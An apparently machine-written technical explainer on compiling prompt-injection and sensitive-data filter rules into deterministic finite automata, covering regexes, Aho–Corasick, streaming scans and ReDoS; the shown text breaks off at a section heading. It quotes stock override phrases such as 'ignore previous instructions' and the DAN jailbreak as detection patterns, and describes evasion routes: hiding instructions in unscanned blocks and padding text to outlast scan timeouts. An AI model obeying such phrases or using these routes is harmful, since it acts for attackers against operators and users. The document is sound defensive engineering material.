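# Deterministic finite automata as filters for prompt injection and prohibited text, and what large rule sets cost in states

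## Input filters, forbidden patterns and finite automata

An input filter is a program that inspects text before a language model reads it, then passes the text on, flags it or blocks it. Many filters search for forbidden patterns, such as phrases common in attacks, strings shaped like passwords or card numbers, and words the operator has banned. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is an abstract machine that can search for all these patterns in one pass through the text. It reads one character at a time, and its only memory is its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A compiler builds the DFA from the patterns in advance, so the running filter does little more than look up one table entry per character.

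Few publications cover DFAs in filters for language models. Much of the theory and measurement comes from the far larger literature on DFAs in network intrusion detection, where programs scan traffic for the signatures of known attacks.

### Where a filter sits and what it does with a match

An application built on a language model usually assembles its prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation and often text from elsewhere, such as retrieved documents or tool output. A filter can inspect any of these, and products differ in which they cover. LangChain4j's *Class PatternBasedPromptInjectionGuardrail*, a component of a Java library for building such applications, checks the user message. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many providers, by default scans the text of every message, including tool results, and the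 arguments of tool calls when they arrive as strings. It does not inspect files, images, audio or certain blocks in a provider's own format that carry search results or documents. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in one of those blocks, and the filter will not check it against the patterns.

OpenRouter offers three actions when a pattern matches. Flagging records the match and forwards the request unchanged. Redaction replaces the matched words with a placeholder and forwards the rest, so the matcher must report where each match begins and ends. Blocking rejects the whole request with an HTTP 403 error before it reaches the model. If several configurations apply to one request, the strictest action applies. The company advises operators to begin by flagging, so that they can see how often the rules match their own traffic before false alarms affect legitimate users. By contrast,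 every built-in input filter in Apache Camel's *LangChain4j Agent*, a component of an open-source integration framework, blocks the request.

### Injected instructions and text of fixed form

Filters look for two different things. One is prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and explains that the attack works because developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt. The model has no built-in boundary between the two and only predicts the next token, or small piece of text. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model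 may treat that text as an instruction.

The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the instruction in a document, web page or tool result that the system will later process. In direct prompt injection, the instruction is in the user's own message. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses the term more broadly and includes users who alter the model's behaviour by accident. It also counts jailbreaking, where the input makes a model disregard its safety rules altogether, as a form of prompt injection. Product rule lists tend to follow this usage and include both jailbreak phrases and injected instructions.

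The other target is fixed-form text that an operator does not want to send to a model at all, such as API keys, card numbers, national identity numbers and banned terms. TrueFoundry's *Regex Pattern Matching*, documentation for a commercial AI gateway, describes one kind of access key for Amazon's cloud as the letters AKIA followed by exactly sixteen capital letters or digits. About 8 × 10²⁴ strings fit that description, and hardly any would appear in ordinary prose by chance. Other formats are looser. The same list's pattern for an Amazon secret key matches any run of forty characters drawn from letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, so it also matches the forty-character identifiers that the version-control system Git commonly gives to saved changes.

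OpenRouter's *Sensitive Info* describes patterns that find email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and keys, which have a fixed form, and a separate language-processing tool that looks for the names of people and places, which don't have a reliable one. Prompt injections are more like names than keys, because a sentence is an injection by virtue of the effect its writer wants it to have on the model, and a pattern can only list wordings that somebody has already thought of.

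### What a rule looks like

A rule consists of one pattern, its category, its severity and the action to take when the pattern matches. Configuration entries in Traefik's *Content Guard*, a filter for web gateways, are similar but have no severity. Each entry holds one or more patterns, a reason such as "credit_card_detected", and a setting that turns blocking on.

The simplest pattern is a literal, a fixed string with no wildcards or alternatives. The *PromptInjectionGuardrail* in Agno, a framework for building AI agents, checks for seventeen literals by default, including "ignore previous instructions", "act as if" and "root access". Literals are easy to write, but they can easily match harmless text, such as a system administrator's question about how to restore root access to a server.

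Regular expressions (regexes), a notation for sets of strings, allow one pattern to cover many wordings. As of July 2026, OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* listed 33 of them in nine categories. One, named forget_instructions, reads:

`forget\s+(all\s+)?(previous|prior|above)\s+(instructions?|rules?|guidelines?|constraints?|directives?)`

Here `\s+` stands for one or more whitespace characters, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes the item before it optional. The rule ignores case. Spacing aside, it covers 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 wordings, from "forget previous instruction" to "forget all above directives". It does not match "forget the previous instructions", because the pattern does not allow "the" in that position.

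Two other rules on the OpenRouter list have a gap in the middle. The rule dan_jailbreak targets a well-known jailbreak called DAN, short for "do anything now". It matches DAN in capitals as a separate word, then any run of characters, then the full phrase. The rule identity_hijack matches "you are now" followed by a word and then, after a gap of at most forty characters, a phrase such as "obey only" or "no limits". Gaps let one rule match many different texts, but they also enlarge an automaton more than any other feature of a pattern.

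LangChain4j's default patterns target similar attacks, in six categories: instruction override, role hijacking, jailbreaks, system prompt leakage, fake delimiters and encoded instructions. The filter makes no external calls. Its developers intend it as the first and least resource-intensive check, to run before any classifier (a trained model that scores how likely an input is to be an attack).

Besides matching patterns against the original message, OpenRouter scans altered copies in which it has removed invisible characters, closed up spaced-out letters, and converted look-alike letters from other alphabets to Latin ones. Rewriting text to a standard form in this way is called normalisation, and it slows detection because one message may need several scans. OpenRouter also decodes Base64 and hexadecimal strings and searches the result for keywords, and a further check catches scrambled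 words such as "ignroe".

### A deterministic automaton for three letters

A DFA has five parts, which textbooks write as (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q, a finite set of states;
- Σ, the alphabet, a finite set of input symbols;
- δ, the transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol;
- q₀, the state in which the automaton starts;
- F, the accepting states, a subset of Q.

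To process a string a₁a₂…aₙ, the automaton starts in state r₀ = q₀ and moves at each step to rᵢ₊₁ = δ(rᵢ, aᵢ₊₁). It accepts the string if the last state, rₙ, is in F, and rejects it otherwise. A filter reports a match when the automaton accepts.

Take a rule that forbids any text containing the letters DAN. Four states are enough. State 0 is the start, and state 3 is the only accepting state. Picture them in a row, with an arrow labelled D from 0 to 1, an arrow labelled A from 1 to 2, and an arrow labelled N from 2 to 3. The remaining arrows either return to an earlier state or loop in place, and the full set looks like this:

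| State | What it records about the text so far | D | A | N | Any other symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No part of DAN in progress | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The text ends in D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The text ends in DA | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | DAN has occurred | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The four columns on the right are the automaton's transition table, the stored array that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. A real filter usually reads bytes as symbols, so each row has 256 entries, and even this four-state automaton would need 1,024.

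On the input DADAN, the automaton passes through states 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and so accepts. It is in state 2 when it reads the third letter, a D, although only an N would complete the pattern. It moves to state 1 instead of 0 because that D may begin a new occurrence. If it fell back to 0, it would miss the match. The filter never rereads a letter, because the current state records everything about the earlier letters that can still affect the result. On PANDA, the automaton passes through states 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, ends outside F, and reports no match.

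An automaton that searches for DAN also matches DANGER when it is written in capitals. The OpenRouter rule avoids this by requiring a word boundary on each side of DAN. An automaton can do the same with a few more states that record whether the previous character belonged to a word.

### Nondeterministic automata and regular languages

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) differs only in its transition function, which gives a set of next states. The set may hold several states or none, so the automaton can be in more than one state at once. It accepts a string if it ends in at least one accepting state.

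In the NFA for DAN, state 0 loops on every symbol, and a D also leads from it to state 1. An A leads from state 1 to state 2, and an N leads from state 2 to state 3, the accepting state, which loops on every symbol. Any other symbol in state 1 or 2 ends that attempt at a match, but state 0 stays occupied, so a new attempt can start at any D and the NFA needs no fallback transitions. On DADAN, the sets of occupied states are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 2}, {0, 1}, {0, 2} and {0, 3}. The last set contains state 3, so the NFA accepts.

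That makes NFAs easy to derive from patterns, but a program that runs one has to update a set of states for each character. A standard procedure called the subset construction converts any NFA into an equivalent DFA, though the DFA can have as many as 2ⁿ states if the NFA has n.

A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. Regular expressions in the strict sense use only single symbols, concatenation, choice between alternatives, and repetition, and they describe exactly the regular languages. This equivalence, known as Kleene's theorem, lets a compiler turn a list of such expressions into an automaton that matches the same strings. Some simple sets are not regular. For example, no finite automaton can check that brackets are properly nested to any depth, because it would have to count the open brackets and has only a fixed number of states.

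Many programming languages extend regexes beyond the strict sense. A backreference, for example, matches only a repeat of whatever text an earlier part of the pattern matched, and in general no finite automaton can check this. MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy*, a prompt filter for a commercial gateway, does not support backreferences, and the 33 patterns that OpenRouter published do not use them. The optional words, alternatives, gaps and word boundaries in OpenRouter's patterns all have equivalents in the strict notation, so a DFA could recognise every rule on the list.

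OpenRouter requires customers to write their own patterns for sensitive data as JavaScript regular expressions. It rejects any that are open to catastrophic backtracking, an extreme slowdown in engines that try one alternative and return to an earlier position when it fails. This suggests that OpenRouter uses an ordinary backtracking engine rather than a precompiled automaton.

The choice between a DFA and a backtracking engine depends first on speed and then on memory. A DFA makes one table look-up per character however many rules it contains, whereas a backtracking engine's running time depends on the pattern and on the text, which an attacker may have written. Matching DAN takes only four states, but the full dan_jailbreak rule requires the DFA to keep track of an earlier DAN for as long as the gap lasts, and a DFA that combines many such rules may need a separate state for each combination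 of first halves already matched. Neither speed nor memory determines what the filter can detect. David C tells developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack, and OpenRouter describes its own pattern screening as "a filter, not a security boundary".

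## Compiling a rule set into one automaton that reads the input once

To turn a list of rules into a single DFA, a compiler parses each pattern, builds an NFA from it and joins the NFAs into one. It then converts the combined NFA to a DFA with the subset construction, merges redundant states and stores the transition table.

Two short rules illustrate each step. Rule 1 forbids `DAN`, and rule 2, `(A|E)ND`, forbids both `AND` and `END`. Their matches can overlap. `DAND` contains `DAN` and, starting one letter later, `AND`, so a filter that found `DAN` and resumed its search after the `N` would miss `AND`.

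### From patterns to a single NFA

A parser converts each pattern to a syntax tree, which shows how concatenation, choice and repetition combine the pattern's parts. The parser can reject backreferences and other features that a finite automaton cannot handle. If a rule ignores case, the parser replaces each letter with a choice between its uppercase and lowercase forms.

Thompson's construction, which Ken Thompson published in 1968, builds an NFA from the tree, starting with the smallest parts. It relies on empty moves, which are transitions that the automaton makes without reading a symbol. The construction has one recipe for each kind of part:

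- A single symbol becomes two states with an arrow between them.
- For concatenation, the end state of one part becomes the start state of the next.
- For a choice, a new start state has empty moves to each alternative, and each alternative has an empty move to a new end state.
- For repetition, one empty move leads from the end of the part back to its beginning, and another skips the part altogether.

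Rule 1 becomes states 1 to 4, joined in order by arrows labelled D, A and N. In rule 2, state 5 has empty moves to states 6 and 8. An A leads from 6 to 7 and an E leads from 8 to 9, and both 7 and 9 have empty moves to state 10. An N leads from 10 to 11, and a D leads from 11 to 12. States 4 and 12 are the accepting states.

Each symbol or operator in a pattern adds at most two states, so the NFA grows in proportion to the pattern's length. TrueFoundry's pattern for a twenty-character Amazon access key needs 21 states if a single transition can match any capital letter or digit.

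Joining the two NFAs takes one more state, state 0, which has empty moves to states 1 and 5 and loops on every symbol. The loop keeps state 0 active, so the filter starts a new attempt at both rules at every position in the text, as if each pattern began with "any run of characters". Without the loop, the automaton could find a forbidden phrase only at the beginning. An automaton that checks whether a web form entry is a valid email address has no such loop because it has to match the whole text, and it gives its answer only after the last character.

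### The subset construction

Each DFA state stands for a set of NFA states that can be occupied at the same time. The construction starts with state 0 and every state reachable from it by empty moves, which gives {0, 1, 5, 6, 8}. For each symbol, it then follows every arrow with that label out of the set and adds the states that empty moves reach. If the resulting set is new, it becomes a DFA state with its own row in the table. The construction repeats these steps for each new set and ends when no row leads to another.

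On the letter A, for example, state 0 loops and state 6 leads to state 7, which has an empty move to state 10. The resulting set contains the five starting states plus 7 and 10. Because state 0 is in every set, the other four starting states are too, and the table below lists only the states beyond these five.

| DFA state | NFA states besides 0, 1, 5, 6, 8 | D | A | E | N | Any other symbol | Report |
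|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | none | q1 | q2 | q3 | q0 | q0 | |
| q1 | 2 | q1 | q4 | q3 | q0 | q0 | |
| q2 | 7, 10 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q5 | q0 | |
| q3 | 9, 10 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q5 | q0 | |
| q4 | 3, 7, 10 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q6 | q0 | |
| q5 | 11 | q7 | q2 | q3 | q0 | q0 | |
| q6 | 4, 11 | q7 | q2 | q3 | q0 | q0 | Rule 1 |
| q7 | 2, 12 | q1 | q4 | q3 | q0 | q0 | Rule 2 |

The 13 NFA states have 8,192 possible subsets, but the subset construction creates only the eight that some text can reach. For certain rules, however, the number of reachable subsets grows exponentially with the number of NFA states.

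The last column comes from the accepting states of the NFA. State q6 contains NFA state 4, where rule 1 ends, so the compiler labels q6 with rule 1. A DFA state that contains the ends of several rules carries all their labels. The filter uses the label to look up the rule's category, severity and action. The earlier DFA for DAN stayed in its accepting state permanently after a match. This one reports a match when it enters an accepting state and then continues through its transitions, so it can find later matches. A filter that only blocks requests can stop at the first report.

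### Merging states and storing the table

Minimisation merges states that lead to the same reports whatever text follows. A standard method starts by grouping states with the same label. Here q6 and q7 each form a group, and the six unlabelled states form a third. The method then splits any group whose states lead to different groups on the same symbol. State q4 separates from the other unlabelled states because N leads from it to q6, and q5 separates because D leads from it to q7. In the next round, q1 separates because A leads from it to q4, and q0 separates from q2 and q3 because N leads from them to q5 but not from q0.

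The compiler never separates q2 from q3, because their rows are identical. One state means that the text so far ends in A and the other that it ends in E, but the same two letters complete a match for rule 2 from either state. The compiler deletes q3 and redirects its incoming arrows to q2. The remaining seven states form the smallest DFA that gives the same reports.

Rule labels can prevent states from merging. If the filter stopped at the first match and recorded only that some rule had matched, q6 and q7 could also merge, which would leave six states. An operator who wants to know which rule fired, or who attaches different actions to different rules, needs the larger automaton.

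The compiler then stores the finished table, which for seven states has 7 × 256 = 1,792 entries.

### The scan

The filter stores only the current state's number. For each byte, it looks up the next state in the current state's row of the transition table, moves to that state, and checks whether it has a label. These steps are the same for any number of rules, because the subset construction has already computed how each byte changes every possible set of partial matches.

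On the input DANDAN, the filter passes through states q1, q4, q6, q7, q4 and q6. It reports rule 1 after the third letter, rule 2 after the fourth and rule 1 again after the sixth. Each letter of AND belongs to two matches, but the filter reads it only once.

The automaton does one look-up per byte, which can mean more than one per character. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of text on the web, the letter é takes two bytes, so the compiler gives it two transitions in a row.

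A DFA reports where a match ends, but the filter also needs to know where it starts to redact it. If a rule's matches all have the same length, as they do here, the filter can subtract that length from the end position. If the lengths vary, a common solution is to compile the reversed pattern into a second DFA and run it backwards from the end of the match. The filter then reads only the matched text twice.

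### Literals and the Aho–Corasick automaton

If every rule is a literal, the compiler can skip the NFAs and build the automaton directly from the phrases. Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, designed the method for a library program that searched titles for keywords and phrases. It cut the program's running time by a factor of five to ten.

Their example uses the four keywords he, she, his and hers. The construction starts with a trie, a tree in which words with the same beginning share a path. Each state stands for the string that leads to it. From the root, h leads to the state "h", from which e leads to "he" and i leads to "hi". The path for "hers" continues from "he", and "she" has a separate path through "s" and "sh".

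When a state has no arrow for the next letter, the automaton follows that state's failure link. The link leads to the state for the longest proper ending of the current state's string that is also the beginning of some keyword. The link from "she" leads to "he", and the link from "sh" leads to "h". The algorithm computes the links level by level, starting nearest the root. To find the link for "she", it follows the already computed link from "sh" to "h", then the arrow for e from "h" to "he".

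Each state also has an output set, which lists the keywords that end there. The state for "she" inherits "he" through its failure link, so its output set contains both words.

When the automaton reads "ushers", it stays at the root on the u. The next three letters take it through "s" and "sh" to "she", where it reports the keywords "she" and "he". That state has no arrow for r, so the automaton follows the failure link to "he" and takes the arrow for r from there to "her". The final s takes it to "hers", which it also reports.

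A letter can require several failure links, but Aho and Corasick prove that a text of n letters takes fewer than 2n transitions in total. Every link leads closer to the root, and every letter read takes the automaton at most one step further away, so the automaton cannot follow more links than it has read letters. Aho and Corasick also describe a DFA version without failure transitions. It stores a next state for every pair of state and symbol, so each letter takes exactly one transition. CP-Algorithms, a tutorial site, gives the construction time as O(mk), where m is the total length of the phrases and k is the number of symbols in the alphabet, because k entries must be filled for each of about m states.

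Adding a phrase to the trie creates at most one state per character, so the automaton has at most one state more than the total number of characters in the phrases. The four keywords have twelve letters in total, so the limit is thirteen states, but their shared beginnings reduce the actual number to ten. The failure links add no states. The longest ending of the text read so far that could begin a phrase determines every shorter one, so the automaton never needs a separate state for a combination of partial matches.

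A list of 1,000 phrases with an average length of 30 characters would therefore need at most 30,001 states. A full DFA table of that size, with two bytes per entry, would take about 15 megabytes. The version with failure links needs far less memory because it stores only the trie's arrows and one link per state, but it may make nearly twice as many transitions. Either version would suit Agno's seventeen default phrases, but OpenRouter's patterns need the general pipeline because they contain repeated whitespace and gaps.

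Antivirus software has long used this method to search files for strings from known malware. *The Aho-Corasick Paradigm in Modern Antivirus Engines* (Gagniuc, Păvăloiu and Dascălu, 2025), a review in the journal *Algorithms*, calls it a cornerstone of signature-based malware detection.

At least one published defence against prompt injection uses an Aho–Corasick filter. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for systems in which a language model works out what a person is doing, such as walking or falling, from wearable motion sensors. The filter gives words on a blacklist a trust score of 0, words on a greylist 0.4, and all other words 1. The defence then removes suspicious words or gives them less weight.

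On a workstation with three graphics cards, this filter and the normalisation step before it together took 6.3 of the whole defence's 78.6 milliseconds. Matching alone took at most that long, and probably much less. At a few nanoseconds per look-up, a compiled matcher would need tens of microseconds for a prompt of several thousand characters.

Wang and colleagues also tested their system with the whole input-cleaning stage switched off. Detection accuracy fell from an average of 85% to between 53% and 57%. That stage cleans the sensor readings as well as the text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the word lists contributed.

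### What compiling in advance saves, and what a rule change costs

A program that receives its rules as text has to parse them and build an automaton before it can match anything. Loading a prebuilt table avoids this work. In *Prezta*, Wei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) measured the saving in a setting where every instruction adds substantial overhead.

Prezta controls access to industrial equipment. The person who wants access runs the access policy on their own computer and sends the equipment a short cryptographic proof that the policy ran correctly and granted the request. The policy runs in a virtual machine that records each step for the proof, so even a short computation can take many seconds to prove. Some policies match a name against a regular expression such as `J.* K.* Hibbert`. With an ordinary regex library, the machine had to parse the pattern and construct the automaton during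 each run, and the proof had to cover both steps.

Wei and colleagues moved compilation to the policy administrator's computer. A compiler there builds an NFA by Thompson's construction, converts it to a DFA and serialises the DFA into a sequence of bytes, which becomes a constant in the policy program. At run time, the program only loads the bytes and looks up transitions.

For the most demanding policy tested, the change reduced the program's own work from 805,388 machine cycles to 153,677, and proof generation time from 176 seconds to 27.3. In separate tests of single patterns, proof time fell from 509 seconds to 14.9 for `B.* Simpson`, and from about 61 seconds to about 7 for the much simpler `read|write`.

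A prompt filter would save far less time per message. The roughly 650,000 cycles saved in the demanding policy would take about a fifth of a millisecond on a 3 GHz processor. An ordinary filter can also compile its rules once at start-up and keep the automaton in memory for later messages. Storing a serialised table is most useful if the filter restarts often, as it may on short-lived cloud servers, or if the rule set is so large that the subset construction is slow.

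The disadvantage of a fixed table is that the administrator has to recompile a Prezta policy whenever it changes. This took Wei and colleagues about two seconds per policy on average, most of it spent turning the program into machine code and generating a key for verifying proofs. The administrator then signs an identifier for the new version and distributes it to the devices. The designers recommend putting an expiry date on each signed identifier so that devices stop accepting old policies.

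When a prompt filter combines all its rules in one DFA, changing any rule requires a new table for all of them, because a single state can track progress towards several rules. State q4 in the worked example, for example, records two letters of progress towards rule 1 and one towards rule 2, so the compiler cannot remove either rule by deleting a block of rows. The compiler can reuse the NFAs of the unchanged rules, but it has to repeat the subset construction and minimisation. The operator then has to test the new table and install it on every server.

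Testing matters because people cannot check a large transition table by reading it. Prezta's proofs show that the program followed its table correctly, but they assume that the table matches the original pattern. A compiler bug would change what a filter blocks without producing an error message. One safeguard is to run the table and an independent regex engine on the same sample texts and compare the results.

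### Continuing a scan across chunks

Because a DFA's only memory is its current state, a filter can stop after any byte, save the state's number and continue from it when more text arrives. Suppose DAND arrives in two chunks, DA and ND. After the first chunk, the automaton from the worked example is in q4. If it continues from there, the N leads to q6 and the D to q7, and the filter reports both rules. If it restarts at q0, it finishes in q1 and reports neither.

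Some filters instead keep the last few characters of each chunk and scan them again with the next one. This works for literals if the overlap is long enough to hold all but one character of the longest phrase. Frost (2026) points out in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that no fixed overlap is long enough for patterns with unlimited gaps, because the text in the gap can be longer than the overlap. OpenRouter's dan_jailbreak rule has such a gap.

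Frost studies filters on a model's output, which many applications send to the user in chunks while the model is still generating it. The application cannot take back a chunk it has sent, so the filter has to decide whether to block each chunk before it goes out. Filtering input is easier in this respect because the application can hold the entire prompt until the scan is complete.

Word boundaries are harder to handle in a stream. The pattern `\bcat\b` matches "cat" only as a separate word. If a chunk ends in "cat", the pattern matches the text so far, but the next chunk may begin with an "s" and turn the word into "cats". Frost's filter checks for a match after each chunk as if the text ended there. If it releases the chunk, it continues from the state it was in before that check, so a provisional match can disappear when the next character arrives. A precompiled DFA can do the same with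 an extra "end of text" column in its table, which the filter checks after each chunk without changing the saved state.

In Frost's policy, each rule has two patterns and applies once both have occurred somewhere in the output. If one chunk completes several rules, the filter reports the one listed first. His matcher builds its DFA transitions during the scan rather than in advance, but it relies on saved state in the same way. He compared its decisions with those of a slower method that, after every chunk, rescans all the text received so far. The two methods always agreed in about 202,000 test cases, which split texts at many points, and versions in Python and TypeScript gave the same results.

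Frost also timed his matcher on 16,384 characters of harmless text and compared it with Python's built-in regex engine, which rescanned the whole text after each chunk. The last column of the table can be calculated from the chunk sizes.

| Characters per chunk | Saved state (ms) | Rescanning (ms) | Characters read by rescanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 | 769.5 | 16.8 million |
| 32 | 31.4 | 192.7 | 4.2 million |
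| 64 | 30.2 | 96.6 | 2.1 million |
| 128 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 1.1 million |
| 512 | 29.4 | 12.4 | 0.3 million |

With saved state, the time hardly depends on chunk size, because the matcher reads each character once. Rescanning is slow with small chunks and faster with large ones. The built-in engine took about 46 nanoseconds per character read, while Frost's matcher took about 1,800. Much of that gap is probably because his matcher is written in Python and the built-in engine in C, so a precompiled table with a scanner in a faster language would likely take less time than rescanning at every chunk size shown here. Frost is the founder and chief technology officer of the company whose product he tested, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results when he published them.

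A saved state is meaningful only with the table that produced it. If an operator installs new rules halfway through a stream, state 4 in the new table may stand for something different. Frost therefore requires each stream to keep the same version of the policy until it ends. If another server takes over and cannot load the saved state, it must rescan the stream from the beginning under the same version.

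## What scanning without backtracking guarantees, compared with ordinary regex engines

The regex engines built into Python, Perl, PHP, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and .NET normally work by backtracking. A filter that calls one of them is no longer limited to one look-up per byte, because the engine may read the same characters many times. This makes little difference on most text, but some patterns can make the engine run practically forever on a short text, and in a prompt filter an attacker may write that text.

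### How backtracking can take exponential time

A backtracking engine follows one path through the pattern at a time. At each choice in the pattern, it takes one option, and if the match later fails, it returns to the most recent choice and tries the next option. Suppose it matches OpenRouter's forget_instructions rule against "forget prior rules". At the "p" it tries the alternative "previous", matches "pr" and fails at the "i". It goes back to the "p", tries "prior" and succeeds. It has matched "pr" twice, which adds almost no time.

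Turoňová, Holík and colleagues (2022), in *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful*, describe this procedure as a depth-first search of all the paths that the text allows through an NFA. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The engine may find a successful path early if the text matches, but it has to try every path before it can report that there is no match.

A repetition inside another repetition can produce such growth. The usual textbook example is `^(a+)+$`, where `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the text and a plus sign means "one or more". The pattern matches any text that consists only of the letter a. The text "aaa!" can't match, but the engine still tries every way of dividing the letters into groups:

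- three letters: (aaa), (aa)(a), (a)(aa), (a)(a)(a)
- two letters: (aa), (a)(a)
- one letter: (a)

After each of these seven divisions it checks for the end of the text and finds another character instead. In general, k letters can be divided in 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways, so n letters followed by an exclamation mark require 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 checks. The times below assume 100 million checks per second.

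| Letters before the "!" | Checks by backtracking | Time | Look-ups by a DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.01 ms | 11 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10 ms | 21 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 11 seconds | 31 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 3 hours | 41 |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 130 days | 51 |

`^(a+)+$` and `^a+$` match the same texts, so a compiler produces the same DFA for both. Its three states indicate whether the text so far is empty, contains only a's, or contains any other character.

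Few people would write `(a+)+` on purpose, but its nested repetition can be hard to spot in other patterns. Someone matching a run of words before a colon might write `(\w+\s*)+:`, where `\w` stands for a letter, digit or underscore and `\s*` for optional whitespace. Because the whitespace is optional, the engine can divide a single long word in exponentially many ways. The problem can also occur without nested repetition. Turoňová and colleagues give the example `(a|b|ab)*bc`, on which the standard engines of Java, Python and .NET stop responding when the text is "ab" fifty times followed by "ac", a total of 102 characters. The engine can read each "ab" as either one unit or two.

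### Slow patterns as a target for attack

In a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) attack, somebody sends text that makes a regex engine run for so long that the service slows down or stops. A slow regex does more harm in a prompt filter, which reads text that may be hostile, than in a program that reads only trusted text. Kirrage, Rathnayake and Thielecke noted the irony in *Static Analysis for Regular Expression Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2013) that pattern matchers, a standard defence against malicious input, are themselves vulnerable to it.

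The problem has caused outages. Turoňová and colleagues cite a 2016 outage at the programming site Stack Overflow, and vulnerable websites built with the Express.js framework. In a dissertation based on large collections of published code, Davis (2020) found that up to 10% of regexes used in practice are at risk, with similar results in eight programming languages.

Most vulnerable regexes take polynomial rather than exponential time, so an attacker needs a longer text to slow them down, which is easy to supply because language models accept long prompts. Suppose a rule has the form `DAN.*do anything now`, where `.*` is a gap of any length, and a 100,000-character text repeats "DAN " 25,000 times. At each DAN, a simple backtracking engine reads to the end of the text and then works back through it, looking for the second phrase. The end is 50,000 characters away on average, so each attempt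 takes about 100,000 steps and the whole scan about 2.5 billion. At 100 million steps per second, that is 25 seconds, and a text ten times as long would take a hundred times as long. Some engines avoid this case by first checking whether "do anything now" occurs at all. A DFA needs 100,000 look-ups, which take well under a millisecond.

An operator can limit the damage with a timeout, but then has to decide what happens to a prompt whose scan didn't finish. If the filter lets it through, an attacker can put text that is slow to scan in front of an injection to get it through. If the filter blocks it, the injection fails, but each such prompt still occupies a processor until the timeout. Limiting how much text the filter scans has a similar weakness, because the attacker can put the injection after the cut-off.

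OpenRouter bans customer patterns that are open to catastrophic backtracking, but to enforce the ban it has to recognise them. Turoňová and colleagues report that tools that analyse a regex without running it have a high rate of false alarms. The alternative is to use an engine that doesn't backtrack.

### What each matching method guarantees

Once a DFA is built, scanning a text of n bytes takes n look-ups, regardless of the number or form of the rules or the content of the text. This guarantee doesn't cover the time or memory needed to build the table, or how long each look-up takes. In a very large table, a look-up can take many times longer when the processor has to fetch the entry from main memory, and an attacker could slow the scan by writing text that visits rarely used states. That would slow it by only a constant factor, so doubling the text would still only double the time.

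Three other methods can run the same pattern. In the table, n is the length of the text and m is the size of the NFA built from the pattern.

| Method | Worst-case scan time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Exponential in n | A stack that can grow with the text |
| NFA simulation | Proportional to n × m | Proportional to m |
| Lazy DFA | Proportional to n while the cache works, n × m or somewhat more when it doesn't | A cache of fixed size |
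| Precompiled DFA | Proportional to n | The whole table, with up to 2ᵐ states |

NFA simulation runs the NFA directly and updates the set of occupied states for each character. It never goes back in the text, so a hostile input can't make it take exponential time. But the work per character depends on the size of that set, which depends on the rules. A filter with ten times as many rules may take ten times as long.

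A lazy DFA carries out the subset construction during the scan. The first time it reads a particular character in a particular state, it computes the transition and stores it, and after that it only has to look it up. Ordinary text tends to revisit a small part of the automaton, so the scan soon runs about as fast as with a precompiled table. The engine builds only the states that the text reaches. Frost's matcher for streamed output also builds its transitions this way.

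Turoňová and colleagues studied several engines of this kind and describe a common policy for limiting the cache. The engine empties the cache when it grows too large. If this happens too often, or if the stored transitions are reused too rarely, the engine stops caching and falls back to NFA simulation. Matching time is then still linear in the length of the text, but the work per character grows with the size of the pattern.

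The best-known engine of this type is Google's RE2. According to its open-source announcement, Google's *RE2* (2010), it was built to avoid two problems with backtracking. Backtracking could take exponential time in systems that process large amounts of data, such as Google's code search. It could also use an unbounded amount of stack, the memory in which a program keeps its place during nested calls, which led to overflows and server crashes.

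Google's current documentation, *RE2, a regular expression library*, guarantees matching time linear in the length of the input and says that the parser, compiler and matcher all work within a memory budget that the user can set. It does not guarantee that RE2 will be the fastest engine on every input. A backtracking engine tries alternatives in order, so it is quick when the first one usually matches, while RE2 follows all of them in parallel, which adds some overhead. Longer and more complex expressions also take more time per character.

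Rust has a similar library, the regex crate ("crate" is Rust's word for a package). docs.rs' *Crate regex* gives its worst case as O(m × n) for every search, where m is the size of the pattern after the compiler has expanded it, which can be far larger than the pattern as written. In this library `\w` covers about 140,000 characters from all the world's scripts, so `\w{100}`, which matches a hundred of them in a row, compiles into quite a large regex. The documentation also warns that some of the faster internal engines can't handle word boundaries that account for all these scripts. A rule that requires DAN as a separate word may therefore run faster with the ASCII version of the boundary.

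These worst-case figures apply to a single search for one match. A filter that redacts text has to find where every match starts and ends, and Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Effective Method of ReDoS Detection for Non-backtracking Engines*, point out that this can take quadratic time even without backtracking. For example, `A.*Z|A` matches a stretch from A to Z if there is one, and otherwise a single A. On a long row of A's, the engine reads to the end looking for a Z, finds none, reports one A, and starts again at the next. A filter that blocks the whole request after the first match avoids this.

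### Counted repetition as a test of the guarantee

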